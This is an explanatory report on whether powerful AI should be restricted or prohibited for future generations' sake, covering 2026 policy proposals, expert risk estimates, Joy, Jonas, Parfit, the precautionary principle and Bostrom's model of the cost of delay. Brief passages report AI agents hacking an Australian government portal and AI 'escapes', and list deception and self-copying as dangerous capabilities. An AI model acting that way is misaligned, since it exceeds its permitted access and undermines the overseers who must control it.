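# Should powerful AI be restricted or prohibited to protect future generations?

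## The question and the terms it needs

Whether to restrict or prohibit powerful artificial intelligence (AI) to protect future generations is a question of ethics and public policy on which politicians and companies openly disagreed in late 2026. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent US ban on "artificial superintelligence", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The leading developers want to slow down rather than stop. In November, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) but described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI becomes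 relative to people. President Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, the Hürriyet Daily News reported in *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

The dispute is about what the builders of powerful AI owe to future generations and what kind of limit, if any, that duty would justify. People in the debate often use the same words to mean different things, so this section defines the terms first.

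### Superintelligence, frontier AI and autonomy

In this report, superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Altman and Brockman describe it as a future development.

Legislators define superintelligence differently. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version of the Sanders-Casar bill covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, and also AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Under the second criterion, a system could count as superintelligent even if it were mediocre at most things. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a summary of the bill with still broader wording, which covers capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range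 of tasks. That might include an AI system about as good as a competent professional.

In US government documents, "superintelligence" may now refer to any AI. In September Trump signed an order requiring federal departments to write "superintelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence", as the Hungarian news site 444 reported in *Trump átnevezte a mesterséges intelligenciát, de továbbra sem szabályozza rendesen* (2026).

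Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model no longer counts as frontier AI once better ones appear. Lawmakers need a fixed threshold, and they usually base it on the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations by a computer. The House bill sets its threshold for "advanced" AI at 10²⁵ operations, which a new federal secretary would adjust every year. Anthropic's June 2026 framework starts from the same number but would regulate only developers that also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder, in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The company expects dangerous models to need less computing over time, so it eventually wants to use thresholds based on what a model can do.

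Autonomy is a system's capacity to choose and carry out actions without a human approving each one. It comes apart from the other two properties:

- A machine that outperformed every scientist and lawyer, but only returned written answers to questions, would be superintelligent and have very little autonomy.
- A computer worm that copies itself from machine to machine has a good deal of autonomy and almost no intelligence.
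- A leading chat model whose user reads each answer before doing anything is frontier AI, with little autonomy and without being superintelligent.

If an operator connects that same chat model to the internet and leaves it to work for hours, its autonomy rises at once. The incidents that alarmed governments in 2026, including the hacking of an Australian government portal by OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks online), involved existing models that were able to act on their own. A law aimed only at superintelligence in the strict sense would not have covered them.

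### Kinds of limit

Containment means building or running a system while limiting what it can reach and do, for example by testing it on computers without internet access. Restriction means allowing a system to be developed or used only under set conditions. Anthropic's June framework is an example, since it would let a government agency block models that pose unacceptable risk. A moratorium is a halt that its supporters intend to be temporary. Prohibition is a legal ban on developing a class of systems, either permanently or until stated conditions are met.

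These form a rough scale, from the limit that leaves developers the most freedom to the one that leaves the least. The order holds only when the limits apply to the same class of systems. For example, the Sanders-Casar bill contains a moratorium on advanced AI, a requirement of federal approval before deployment, and a permanent ban on superintelligence. While it lasted, the moratorium would stop more work than the ban, because nobody could train, modify or fine-tune any system above the bill's computing threshold.

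A prohibition "until conditions are met" can also look much like a strict restriction, since both may forbid the same project today. The difference is that a developer under a restriction can apply and try to show that its own system qualifies, whereas a prohibition stops everyone from building until someone lifts it. OpenAI's November proposal is closer to a restriction. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (A News, 2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

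Amodei's position shows why these terms need to be used carefully. He rejects a pause, but WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he has put off the initial training of Anthropic's latest model by at least six weeks. In the terms above, that is a short, voluntary moratorium by one company on one model. He also wants legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, with little or no human involvement in its full form. Those limits would apply to a method of developing AI rather than to a class of finished systems.

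### Responsibility and the problem of many hands

Suppose a nurse injures a patient by giving the wrong drug, because a pharmacist carelessly mislabelled the bottle. The nurse is causally responsible because her action helped bring about the injury. The pharmacist bears backward-looking responsibility, which means being answerable, blameworthy or liable for what has happened. Even if the hospital's managers had no part in the error, they now have forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to prevent harm or bring about good in the future. They should change how the pharmacy labels its bottles. One person can be responsible in all three senses.

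With AI there are far more contributors. Researchers find the methods, and executives decide what to train and when to release it. Investors pay for the computers, states permit or subsidise the work, and users supply revenue and a reason to build the next model. Nearly all of them can say, with some truth, that the outcome would have been much the same without them. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a result and no single contribution is decisive, no one seems responsible, even though people plainly caused it.

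A single company may have little control over how fast AI advances. By Amodei's estimate, the gap between American AI companies is usually a few months at most, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. If he is right, a leading company that quit would delay frontier AI by months, unless its exit changed what the others did. Influence is even more dispersed among investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share offering, and hardly any buyer could have stopped the company by declining to invest.

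Governments and companies also look to each other to act. Amodei argued in September that regulation is the most effective way to slow development because it also binds those unwilling to slow down, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. Trump's answer that month was a voluntary accord, which 444 interprets as letting companies choose their own evaluators. States also differ over international action. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a compact on AI in November 2027, the Associated Press (2026) reported. But a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*.

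People can still be responsible for a harm that would have happened without them. If ten people push a parked car into a river and eight would have been enough, none of the ten made the difference, but all ten did wrong. The many-hands problem does make it difficult to say how large each person's share of the responsibility is and who should act first.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put that question to 272 AI experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. It considered 24 risks, but members rated only those they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they scored the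 responsibility of seven types of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

Developers of general-purpose AI received a median score of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks. "Governance actors", which include governments, regulators and standards bodies, also scored 4 or 5 on most risks. Affected stakeholders, such as consumers and employees subject to AI decisions, received 2 or 3 on most. Yet the panel judged these stakeholders and AI users the most vulnerable, at 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if more than 60% of answers fell on the median and at least 90% fell within one point of it. The panel reached consensus on the scores for general-purpose developers on most risks.

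The result is fairly strong evidence of where specialists think the duty lies, and weaker evidence on several of the candidates above. "Developer" was a single category, so the scores cannot divide responsibility between a researcher and the executive she works for, and investors had no category. The write-up is inconsistent about users, giving them moderate responsibility at most in one place and moderate to high in another. The panel also gave a single score that combined an actor's obligation to address a risk, its capability to do so, and its causal influence on the harm. The first two are forward-looking and the third is causal, and the score did not cover blame. Saeri and colleagues add that disagreement about responsibility is largely normative, so more data would not settle it.

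They also see a danger in this pattern, because responsibility that many actors share can become an "accountability sink", where nobody in particular holds it. The two groups with the highest scores may also fail together, because companies under competitive pressure have a reason to lobby governments for weaker rules.

### People who do not yet exist

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the people who could lose from it have not been born yet. Campaigners have begun to argue on their behalf. For example, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a British opinion piece, presents a ban as something owed to present voters and to "those to come".

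Future people cannot protect themselves from today's risks in the ways that living people can. Someone alive now can refuse consent to a risk, vote against the government that allows it, or sue the company responsible for a loss. A person born in 2150 can do none of this while the decision is still open, and the company may no longer exist by the time they are born. After an extinction there would be nobody to compensate. Saeri and colleagues point out that in aviation or medicine, a mixture of mandatory standards, enforcement and liability protects the public from risks that others control, and that these mechanisms are "nascent or absent" for AI. Liability helps later generations least because it needs a claimant. Standards can cover them, but only if people alive now write them to do so. Even the Delphi panel had no category for future people and looked only five years ahead. Philosophers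 also raise the non-identity problem, which is the difficulty of saying that a choice harms people who would not have existed without it.

Future people would not necessarily favour restraint. They would also inherit the benefits of AI, and they can't lobby for those any more than they can lobby for protection from its risks. Amodei expects large gains in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, and Altman and Brockman write that AI is already helping to find treatments for diseases. Anyone who claims to speak for later generations has to weigh the benefits they would lose under a ban against the harms it would prevent.

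### Estimates of the risk

The Delphi panel also estimated how likely catastrophe is. For each risk the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They did so once on the assumption that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. These are the panel's average probabilities for the five risks it rated most severe:

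| Risk | Current practices (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying that could cause harm through misuse or accident. Under current practices, the panel estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of the 24 risks. Adding these figures would be a mistake, because the risks overlap and the panel did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs.

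These probabilities cover events the world can recover from, such as a loss of $100 billion, so they are not probabilities of extinction. Estimates are much lower for more severe events. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths, that produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They also cite an estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century, from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, reported in 2023. Published estimates therefore range from about 0.01% to more than 20%, and much of the spread comes from asking about different events over different periods.

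All of these estimates are judgments, because nobody can count past AI catastrophes and divide by the number of chances, as an insurer does with house fires. Saeri and colleagues say that their averages summarise belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The narrow intervals in the table reflect uncertainty about what the panel's average is, not about whether it is right. It may be too high. Some experts volunteered for the study, and people worried about AI are more likely to volunteer. Earlier research also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

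In January 2026, Amodei wrote of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-level damage without fast and sensible intervention, as reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By November he was arguing that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and he objected to treating AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The two statements are compatible because both make the risk depend on what people do, but this also makes them hard to test. Some employees go further than company leaders. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" on the current path.

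Others think the danger is negligible or reject the terms used to describe it. Trump told the Asian and Pacific leaders that the technology is "almost completely good". In their 2025 AI Snake Oil essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that superintelligence is "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, with people and organisations keeping control, but they give no probabilities. The escapes and intrusions of 2026 count against their confidence that people can keep control without drastic measures, though not against their doubts about the concept of superintelligence. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI does turn out to be a normal technology, which could be true even if the concept is coherent.

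## Joy and Jonas on renouncing technology for future people

People proposed giving up dangerous technologies for the sake of later generations well before today's AI companies existed. *Why the future doesn't need us*, by Bill Joy, appeared in Wired magazine in April 2000, when Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. He had worked on the Unix operating system and designed microprocessors, and he wrote that he was not a Luddite. But he had come to think that three fields could lead to human extinction: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines and materials molecule by molecule) and robotics, which for him included machines as intelligent as people. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work in all three.

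### How the new technologies differed from earlier weapons

Joy worried most about self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a machine or organism that copies itself can turn a small accident into a large one. Nanotechnologists called their worst case "gray goo," in which artificial replicators, tougher than natural bacteria, spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere in days. Joy also thought it would be a small step from one intelligent robot to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself.

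Joy also worried about who would have access to the new technologies. A state needed rare materials and closely guarded information to build an atomic bomb, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to need large-scale facilities. He expected the new technologies to need none of these, so that a small group or even one person could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Governments had developed most 20th-century weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing these technologies for sale and would not profit from publicising the dangers.

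Frontier AI fits this description only in part. A developer needs a very large data centre full of specialised chips to train a leading model, which makes training more like enriching uranium than like the technologies Joy described. But once the model is trained, anyone who obtains the file containing its parameters can copy it at almost no cost. A government therefore has its best chance of controlling such a model before training finishes.

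Joy's forecasts have a mixed record. He thought a breakthrough enabling molecular assemblers, the machines behind the gray goo scenario, was quite likely within 20 years, and nobody has built one. He also thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, which looks less far-fetched now than it did in 2000.

### What Joy meant by relinquishment

Joy considered two ways of living with the danger and rejected both. Colonising space would leave most people behind and might take the same problems along. He thought defensive shields would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. The only option he saw left was what he called relinquishment, which meant not developing the technologies that are too dangerous, by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

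This is a prohibition in the sense defined earlier, and a far-reaching one because it applies to research as well as finished systems. Joy did not say exactly what it should cover, and a legislator would need a much more precise rule. He did not want to end all genetic engineering, since he thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care.

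Joy's main precedent was the US decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. By his account, the US realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country would be more secure if it did not pursue them. International treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at high personal risk. He held that he would be morally obliged to stop his own work on software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous.

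Joy mostly appealed to common sense, and for an ethical basis he turned to a book by the Dalai Lama. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas had already made a more systematic argument.

### Jonas's argument

Jonas sketched an ethics for an age of powerful technology in a 1972 lecture, *Technology and Responsibility*, and developed it in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984). Earlier moral rules, such as "love thy neighbour", applied to people who were alive at the same time and could deal with one another. Jonas thought such rules were adequate while human power was small, because nature recovered from whatever people did to it and nobody could affect the distant future very much. Modern technology changed that because its effects are vast and cumulative, and some are irreversible.

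His argument can be laid out like this:

1. People alive now have the power to decide whether anyone will live in the far future, and under what conditions.
2. Whoever has power over something vulnerable is responsible for it, even if it can never give anything in return.
3. So people alive now have a duty to ensure that humanity continues, in a form worth the name.
4. People may gamble with their own interests, and sometimes they have to gamble with those of others, but nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole.
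5. Our ability to predict what a technology will do lags behind our ability to build it.
6. Therefore, when a technology might end or permanently deform human life, the bad forecast should count for more than the good one.

Jonas modeled the duty to future people on the care that parents owe a newborn, who has a claim on them because it is helpless and they can help. Unlike many moral and legal obligations, such as respecting each other's property, this duty does not depend on an exchange. No exchange is possible with someone born in 2150, who can do nothing for us.

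Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes Jonas's rule for forecasts: "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". Jonas called the method behind this rule the heuristics of fear. A heuristic is an aid to discovery, and Jonas thought people discover what they value by imagining its loss. He meant a deliberate fear, not panic. People fear their own violent death without prompting, but they do not naturally fear for strangers a century away, so Jonas thought they had a duty to imagine the calamities those strangers might face and to let themselves be moved by them.

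A warning of this kind can succeed by prompting people to prevent the disaster it predicts. The Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* quotes Jonas as saying that people prophesy doom to avert it, and that it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards. That is fair to someone whose warning caused others to act, but it does not help anyone tell a useful warning from a baseless one, since the disaster does not happen in either case.

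The ban on gambling with humanity is the most demanding premise. Joy recounts that before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and that a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, that is an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives, without counting later generations. Someone weighing expected harms and benefits could have accepted that risk to end a world war, but Jonas's rule would have required the physicists to stop. Almost any large undertaking has some tiny chance of contributing to human extinction, so a rule that ignored probability would forbid nearly all of them. The premise therefore needs a probability threshold, which Jonas's argument does not include.

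Critics have also questioned the basis for Jonas's duty to the future. Jonas conceded that a person can sacrifice the future to the present without contradiction, so logic alone cannot establish a duty not to do so. In the book he based the duty on a theory of nature, which holds that living things have purposes, that having purposes is good in itself, and that human beings must continue because only they can take responsibility for anything. Dinneen points to an endnote in which Jonas admits that the starting point relies on readers' "spontaneous preference" for purpose over purposelessness. Someone without that preference has no reason to accept the rest of the theory. Still, many people who reject the theory already believe that humanity should survive, and they can accept the duty on other grounds.

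Jonas also saw a political difficulty, since "the unborn are powerless" in a representative government, which answers only to present interests. In the book he considered whether an ecological crisis might require a benevolent tyranny, or even a "noble lie" told to the public for its own good, and some readers accused him of authoritarianism. Dinneen defends him by arguing that these passages were themselves exercises in the heuristics of fear, which Jonas wrote so that people would change their ways before anyone forced them to. Even if Dinneen is right, someone still has to speak for future people, who can never correct or dismiss their representative.

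### Two AI policies and the non-identity problem

It is hard to defend the claim that reckless AI developers would harm people in the next century, though this is the obvious way to apply Jonas's conclusion. The British philosopher Derek Parfit explained why in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

Suppose that in 2027 a government has to choose between Race, a policy that lets companies automate as fast as they can, and Restrain, which makes them go slowly for 30 years. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Everyone develops from a particular egg and sperm, so a couple who conceive even a month later will have a different child. These differences spread, and after a century hardly anyone alive under one policy would have existed under the other.

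Ada is born in 2130 under Race. Her life is worth living, but machines make nearly all important decisions and people cannot take that power back. Under Restrain, Ada never exists. Ben exists instead and lives in a society that governs itself. The numbers below are levels of wellbeing, and any life above zero is worth living.

| | Race | Restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 40 | never exists |
| Ben | never exists | 80 |

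Race isn't worse for Ada, who would never have existed without it, or for Ben, who never exists under it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. So if everybody in 2130 is in the position of Ada or Ben, people who hold this view have to say that Race is no worse for the people of 2130, even though most people would say it is the worse policy.

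Parfit concluded that morality cannot be only about effects on particular people. He proposed that if the same number of people would live in either outcome, the one where people are worse off is worse, even if different people live in each. This principle gives the expected answer about Race and Restrain, but it does not cover choices that change how many people will live. Parfit looked for one that would, but did not find one that satisfied him.

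Other philosophers appeal to rights. Perhaps everyone has a right to take part in governing their own society, and Race ensures that Ada's right will go unfulfilled. She could then have a complaint even though she is glad to be alive. But if she could have chosen, she would presumably have accepted the violation in order to exist.

The problem weakens Jonas's argument less than those of campaigners who speak of harm to future individuals, because the duty he described is to keep humanity going and is not owed to Ada or Ben in particular. The problem also matters less the sooner a disaster comes, because most people who will be alive in 2035 have already been born and can be made worse off in the ordinary sense. If the danger from AI lies mainly in the next decade or two, the case for restraint can rest largely on harm to people already alive.

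### Why extinction would be bad

Ada exists and could ask why earlier generations left her without self-government, but nobody would be alive to ask such a question after an extinction. The victims of the catastrophe would be the people it killed, not later generations, who would never exist.

Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between the first two than between the last two. He believed the difference between losing 99% and losing everyone was much greater, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might live for millions of years.

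His reasoning depends on impersonal value, the idea that a future full of good lives and achievements is better than an empty one even though nobody would miss it. This makes extinction extraordinarily bad. But if good lives add value simply by existing, people seem to have a moral reason to create as many of them as possible, which many find hard to accept. The huge number of possible future people could also justify almost any sacrifice by the living. Jonas did not add up value in this way. He held that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness persistently outweighed happiness. That is also hard to accept, since it would oblige people to prolong a miserable future.

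A simpler answer appeals to the interests of people alive today. If AI killed everyone, more than eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, and a person-affecting view condemns that without any reference to the unborn. This is enough to justify serious precautions against a near-term catastrophe. However, it gives no reason to object if humanity dies out painlessly in 500 years, and it can also count in favour of speed, because some living people will die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled that cost of delay.)

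The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagined people learning that they will live out their normal lives but that no more children will ever be born. He argued that much of what people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer or handing on a tradition, would lose its point even for those who never expected to see the results. Extinction would therefore damage the lives of people who die before it happens. But this answer leaves open whether the successors who continue our projects have to be human. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to replace us, and someone who shares his outlook might see them as continuing our work. Joy disagreed, writing that such robots "would in no sense be our children".

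An AI disaster that kills everyone in the 2030s would be bad on all three of these accounts. They differ on how much present benefit is worth giving up to make one less likely, and impersonal value supports far greater sacrifices than the interests of living people do.

### The precautionary principle

According to Dinneen, scholars generally credit Jonas with laying the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, although he never used the term. Klotz (2026) writes in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that, under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautions when an action threatens serious or irreversible harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a similar statement but limits it to cost-effective measures.

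Taken literally, this wording is modest. It rules out one excuse for doing nothing but does not specify which precautions to take. Klotz goes further and uses the principle to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that the risks are manageable. Some even stricter versions forbid an activity until someone has proved it safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strict versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, an AI system might be able to design both medicines and viruses. If a company releases it, a terrorist might use it to start a pandemic. If the government bans it, people may die of diseases it would have helped treat. Both choices threaten serious, irreversible harm and nobody has proved either safe, so the principle forbids both. In practice, people notice only the danger they are already thinking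 about, so the principle's guidance seems clear. Jonas's rule about forecasts has the same weakness when there is a prophecy of doom for each choice.

Sunstein and others responded with narrower versions of the precautionary principle that apply only to irreversible or catastrophic harm. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended one based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thought this rule reasonable only when there are no reliable probabilities, the cautious option doesn't require people to give up much that they care about, the bad outcomes of the alternatives are unacceptable, and the threat is realistic.

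Extinction is plainly unacceptable, and the published estimates of AI risk are judgments rather than reliable probabilities. But the condition about giving up little is doubtful, because supporters of rapid development expect AI to cure major diseases and greatly reduce poverty, and most people care a great deal about these benefits.

For this reason, the narrower principle supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban. After a ten-year moratorium, later generations would still receive the benefits of advanced AI, although some people alive now would not. A permanent ban gives up those benefits for good, and if advanced AI is necessary for a flourishing future, the ban might count as a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Allowing AI and banning it could then both lead to irreversible catastrophe, and the principle would again give no answer.

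### Replies to Joy

Many scientists would object first to the idea of forbidden knowledge. Joy quoted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said in November 1945 that a scientist must believe knowledge has intrinsic value and be "willing to take the consequences". Joy accepted that open inquiry is a basic value of society, but thought it had to give way if it risked everyone's extinction. A scientist's willingness is not enough when the risk is extinction, because most of the people who would bear the consequences are not scientists and never agreed to the risk.

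Societies already limit how researchers may acquire knowledge. For example, doctors may not experiment on people without their consent, however much they might learn. A limit on training very large AI models would be similar, since it would restrict an expensive industrial activity but leave people free to think and publish. The freedom-of-inquiry objection is therefore weaker against such limits than against the broad relinquishment that Joy proposed. The objection still has some force because safety researchers may need access to powerful models to learn how to control them.

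Other critics thought relinquishment could not work. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published on the website Extropy.org, called Joy's thoughts about it unrealistic. The usual worry is that only careful people would stop, leaving the technology to careless ones. Joy acknowledged that compliance is harder to verify when forbidden activities are hard to tell from legitimate ones, which he considered a particular problem with commercial technologies. He wanted a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale.

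That was an unfortunate model, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it, without penalty. The treaty may still have deterred other states, and some scientists have halted their own research without a treaty. Large AI data centres are easier to find than a small biological laboratory, so a ban on the biggest training runs is more likely to work than a ban on an area of knowledge. Such a ban would become less effective if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with fewer chips.

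Klotz says the most compelling objection to his case for caution is that advanced technology protects people from other dangers. A sufficiently intelligent species might deflect an asteroid or cure a new disease, whereas no unintelligent species can deliberately prevent a mass extinction. He answers that this ability is unproven, and that intelligent species seem to create dangers faster than they find ways to deal with them.

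Natural dangers alone give little reason to hurry. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried even a 1% chance of extinction per century, the odds of surviving that long would have been less than one in a trillion, so the real risk is probably far lower. (This inference is not certain, because nobody would be around to make it if humanity had died out.) The argument from protection is stronger for dangers that people create, such as engineered pandemics, because we have no comparable record of surviving them. Joy gave the example of a proposed nanotechnological immune system that might attack the biosphere it was built to defend. But some defences, such as a system that detects new viruses early, are useful and do not replicate. Restriction has an advantage over relinquishment because it can allow defensive tools while holding back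 the most dangerous systems.

### What people might owe to artificial minds

If an AI system could suffer, its makers would have duties to it as well as to people. In 2021, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium, until at least 2050, on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. Klotz cites his concern that such research might cause a "second explosion of negative phenomenology". Phenomenology here means subjective experience, and Metzinger feared that artificial beings would suffer in very large numbers, as animals have since they evolved.

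Developers cannot use the non-identity problem as a defense in this case. Ada could not complain about the policy that led to her birth because her life was worth living. But if a being exists only to suffer, its life is not worth living, and its maker has done something wrong even though the being would not otherwise have existed.

The moratorium would be very hard to enforce, because researchers disagree about what consciousness is and have no accepted test for it. A ban on projects that openly aim at consciousness would miss any system that became conscious by accident, while a ban on every system that might conceivably be conscious could cover much of today's AI. The moratorium also concerns a different property from the one that worried Joy. It would allow a superintelligent system that felt nothing, however dangerous that system was to people.

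Klotz argues that general intelligence itself may be bad for those who have it. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like it. He cites research finding that mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Small bodies and flexible diets helped animals survive past mass extinctions, but there is no evidence that cleverness did. Humans went from farming to nuclear weapons in only about 10,000 years. Klotz concludes that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that endangers the species that has it. If so, even an AI that faithfully pursued human values could inherit the same tendency, and its makers might be creating beings with poor prospects.

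The biological comparison is weaker than it looks, because horseshoe crabs are a lineage of many species, most of them extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is a single young species. It would be fairer to compare horseshoe crabs with primates, which have existed for tens of millions of years. Humans also may not be the only organisms to have endangered themselves. Cyanobacteria added oxygen to the air more than two billion years ago, and some geologists think this set off an ice age that nearly wiped out life on Earth, including the cyanobacteria. Klotz acknowledges that his sample favours survivors, the analogy between biological and artificial intelligence is imperfect, and the evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

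His moral conclusion also needs another step, because individuals are the ones who can suffer, and they may live good lives even if their species dies out early. Human parents pass general intelligence on to their children, and few people think this wrongs the children. Klotz uses the comparison with parents to argue that makers of conscious AI would owe their creations the kind of care that parents owe a child. He also discusses the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who goes further and argues that developers should not build machines to which people would have such obligations, because caring for them would take resources away from those who already need help. Klotz does not call for a ban on artificial general intelligence, but he thinks research programmes and funding agencies should have to explain why general intelligence is valuable instead of taking its value for granted.

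## Bostrom's model of what delay costs people alive today

Joy and Jonas worried mainly about what people might lose by going ahead with a dangerous technology. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much people alive today would lose by waiting. The paper is surprising coming from him, because he is best known for warning about human extinction.

Bostrom compares AI development to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas some critics compare it to Russian roulette. Without an operation, the patient has a small chance of dying on any given day, but the risk accumulates and the disease will soon be fatal. The operation might kill the patient or give them many healthy years. In Bostrom's analogy, humanity's fatal condition is disease and ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could develop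 treatments for most of what kills them.

Bostrom's analysis uses a narrow person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Including people born later would change little, because of the non-identity problem. He leaves the interests of possible future generations to later work, along with stranger considerations such as digital minds and the chance that we live in a simulation. He also writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

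### The break-even risk

Suppose first that the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let p be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. If people have L₀ years left on average without superintelligence, and would have L₁ years after a successful launch, then launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, or equivalently p < 1 − L₀/L₁.

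Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). For L₁, he assumes medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1/0.0007). The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Nearly all of that result comes from the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33%. If it added one year, the break-even risk would be about 2%.

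The 97% figure means only that launching is better than never launching. Bostrom does not recommend taking that much risk, and anyone who can make the launch safer by waiting has a third option.

### The best time to launch

To include that option, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ the risk today and r the rate at which the risk falls. If the launch happens in t years, the expected number of years a person has left is

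E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years it would bring. Setting the derivative to zero shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and p* is about 19%. Someone who puts today's risk at 20% should then wait eight months, and someone who puts it at 50% should wait about nine years. At a risk of 97%, launching now breaks even in the simple model, but here the wait is about 16 years.

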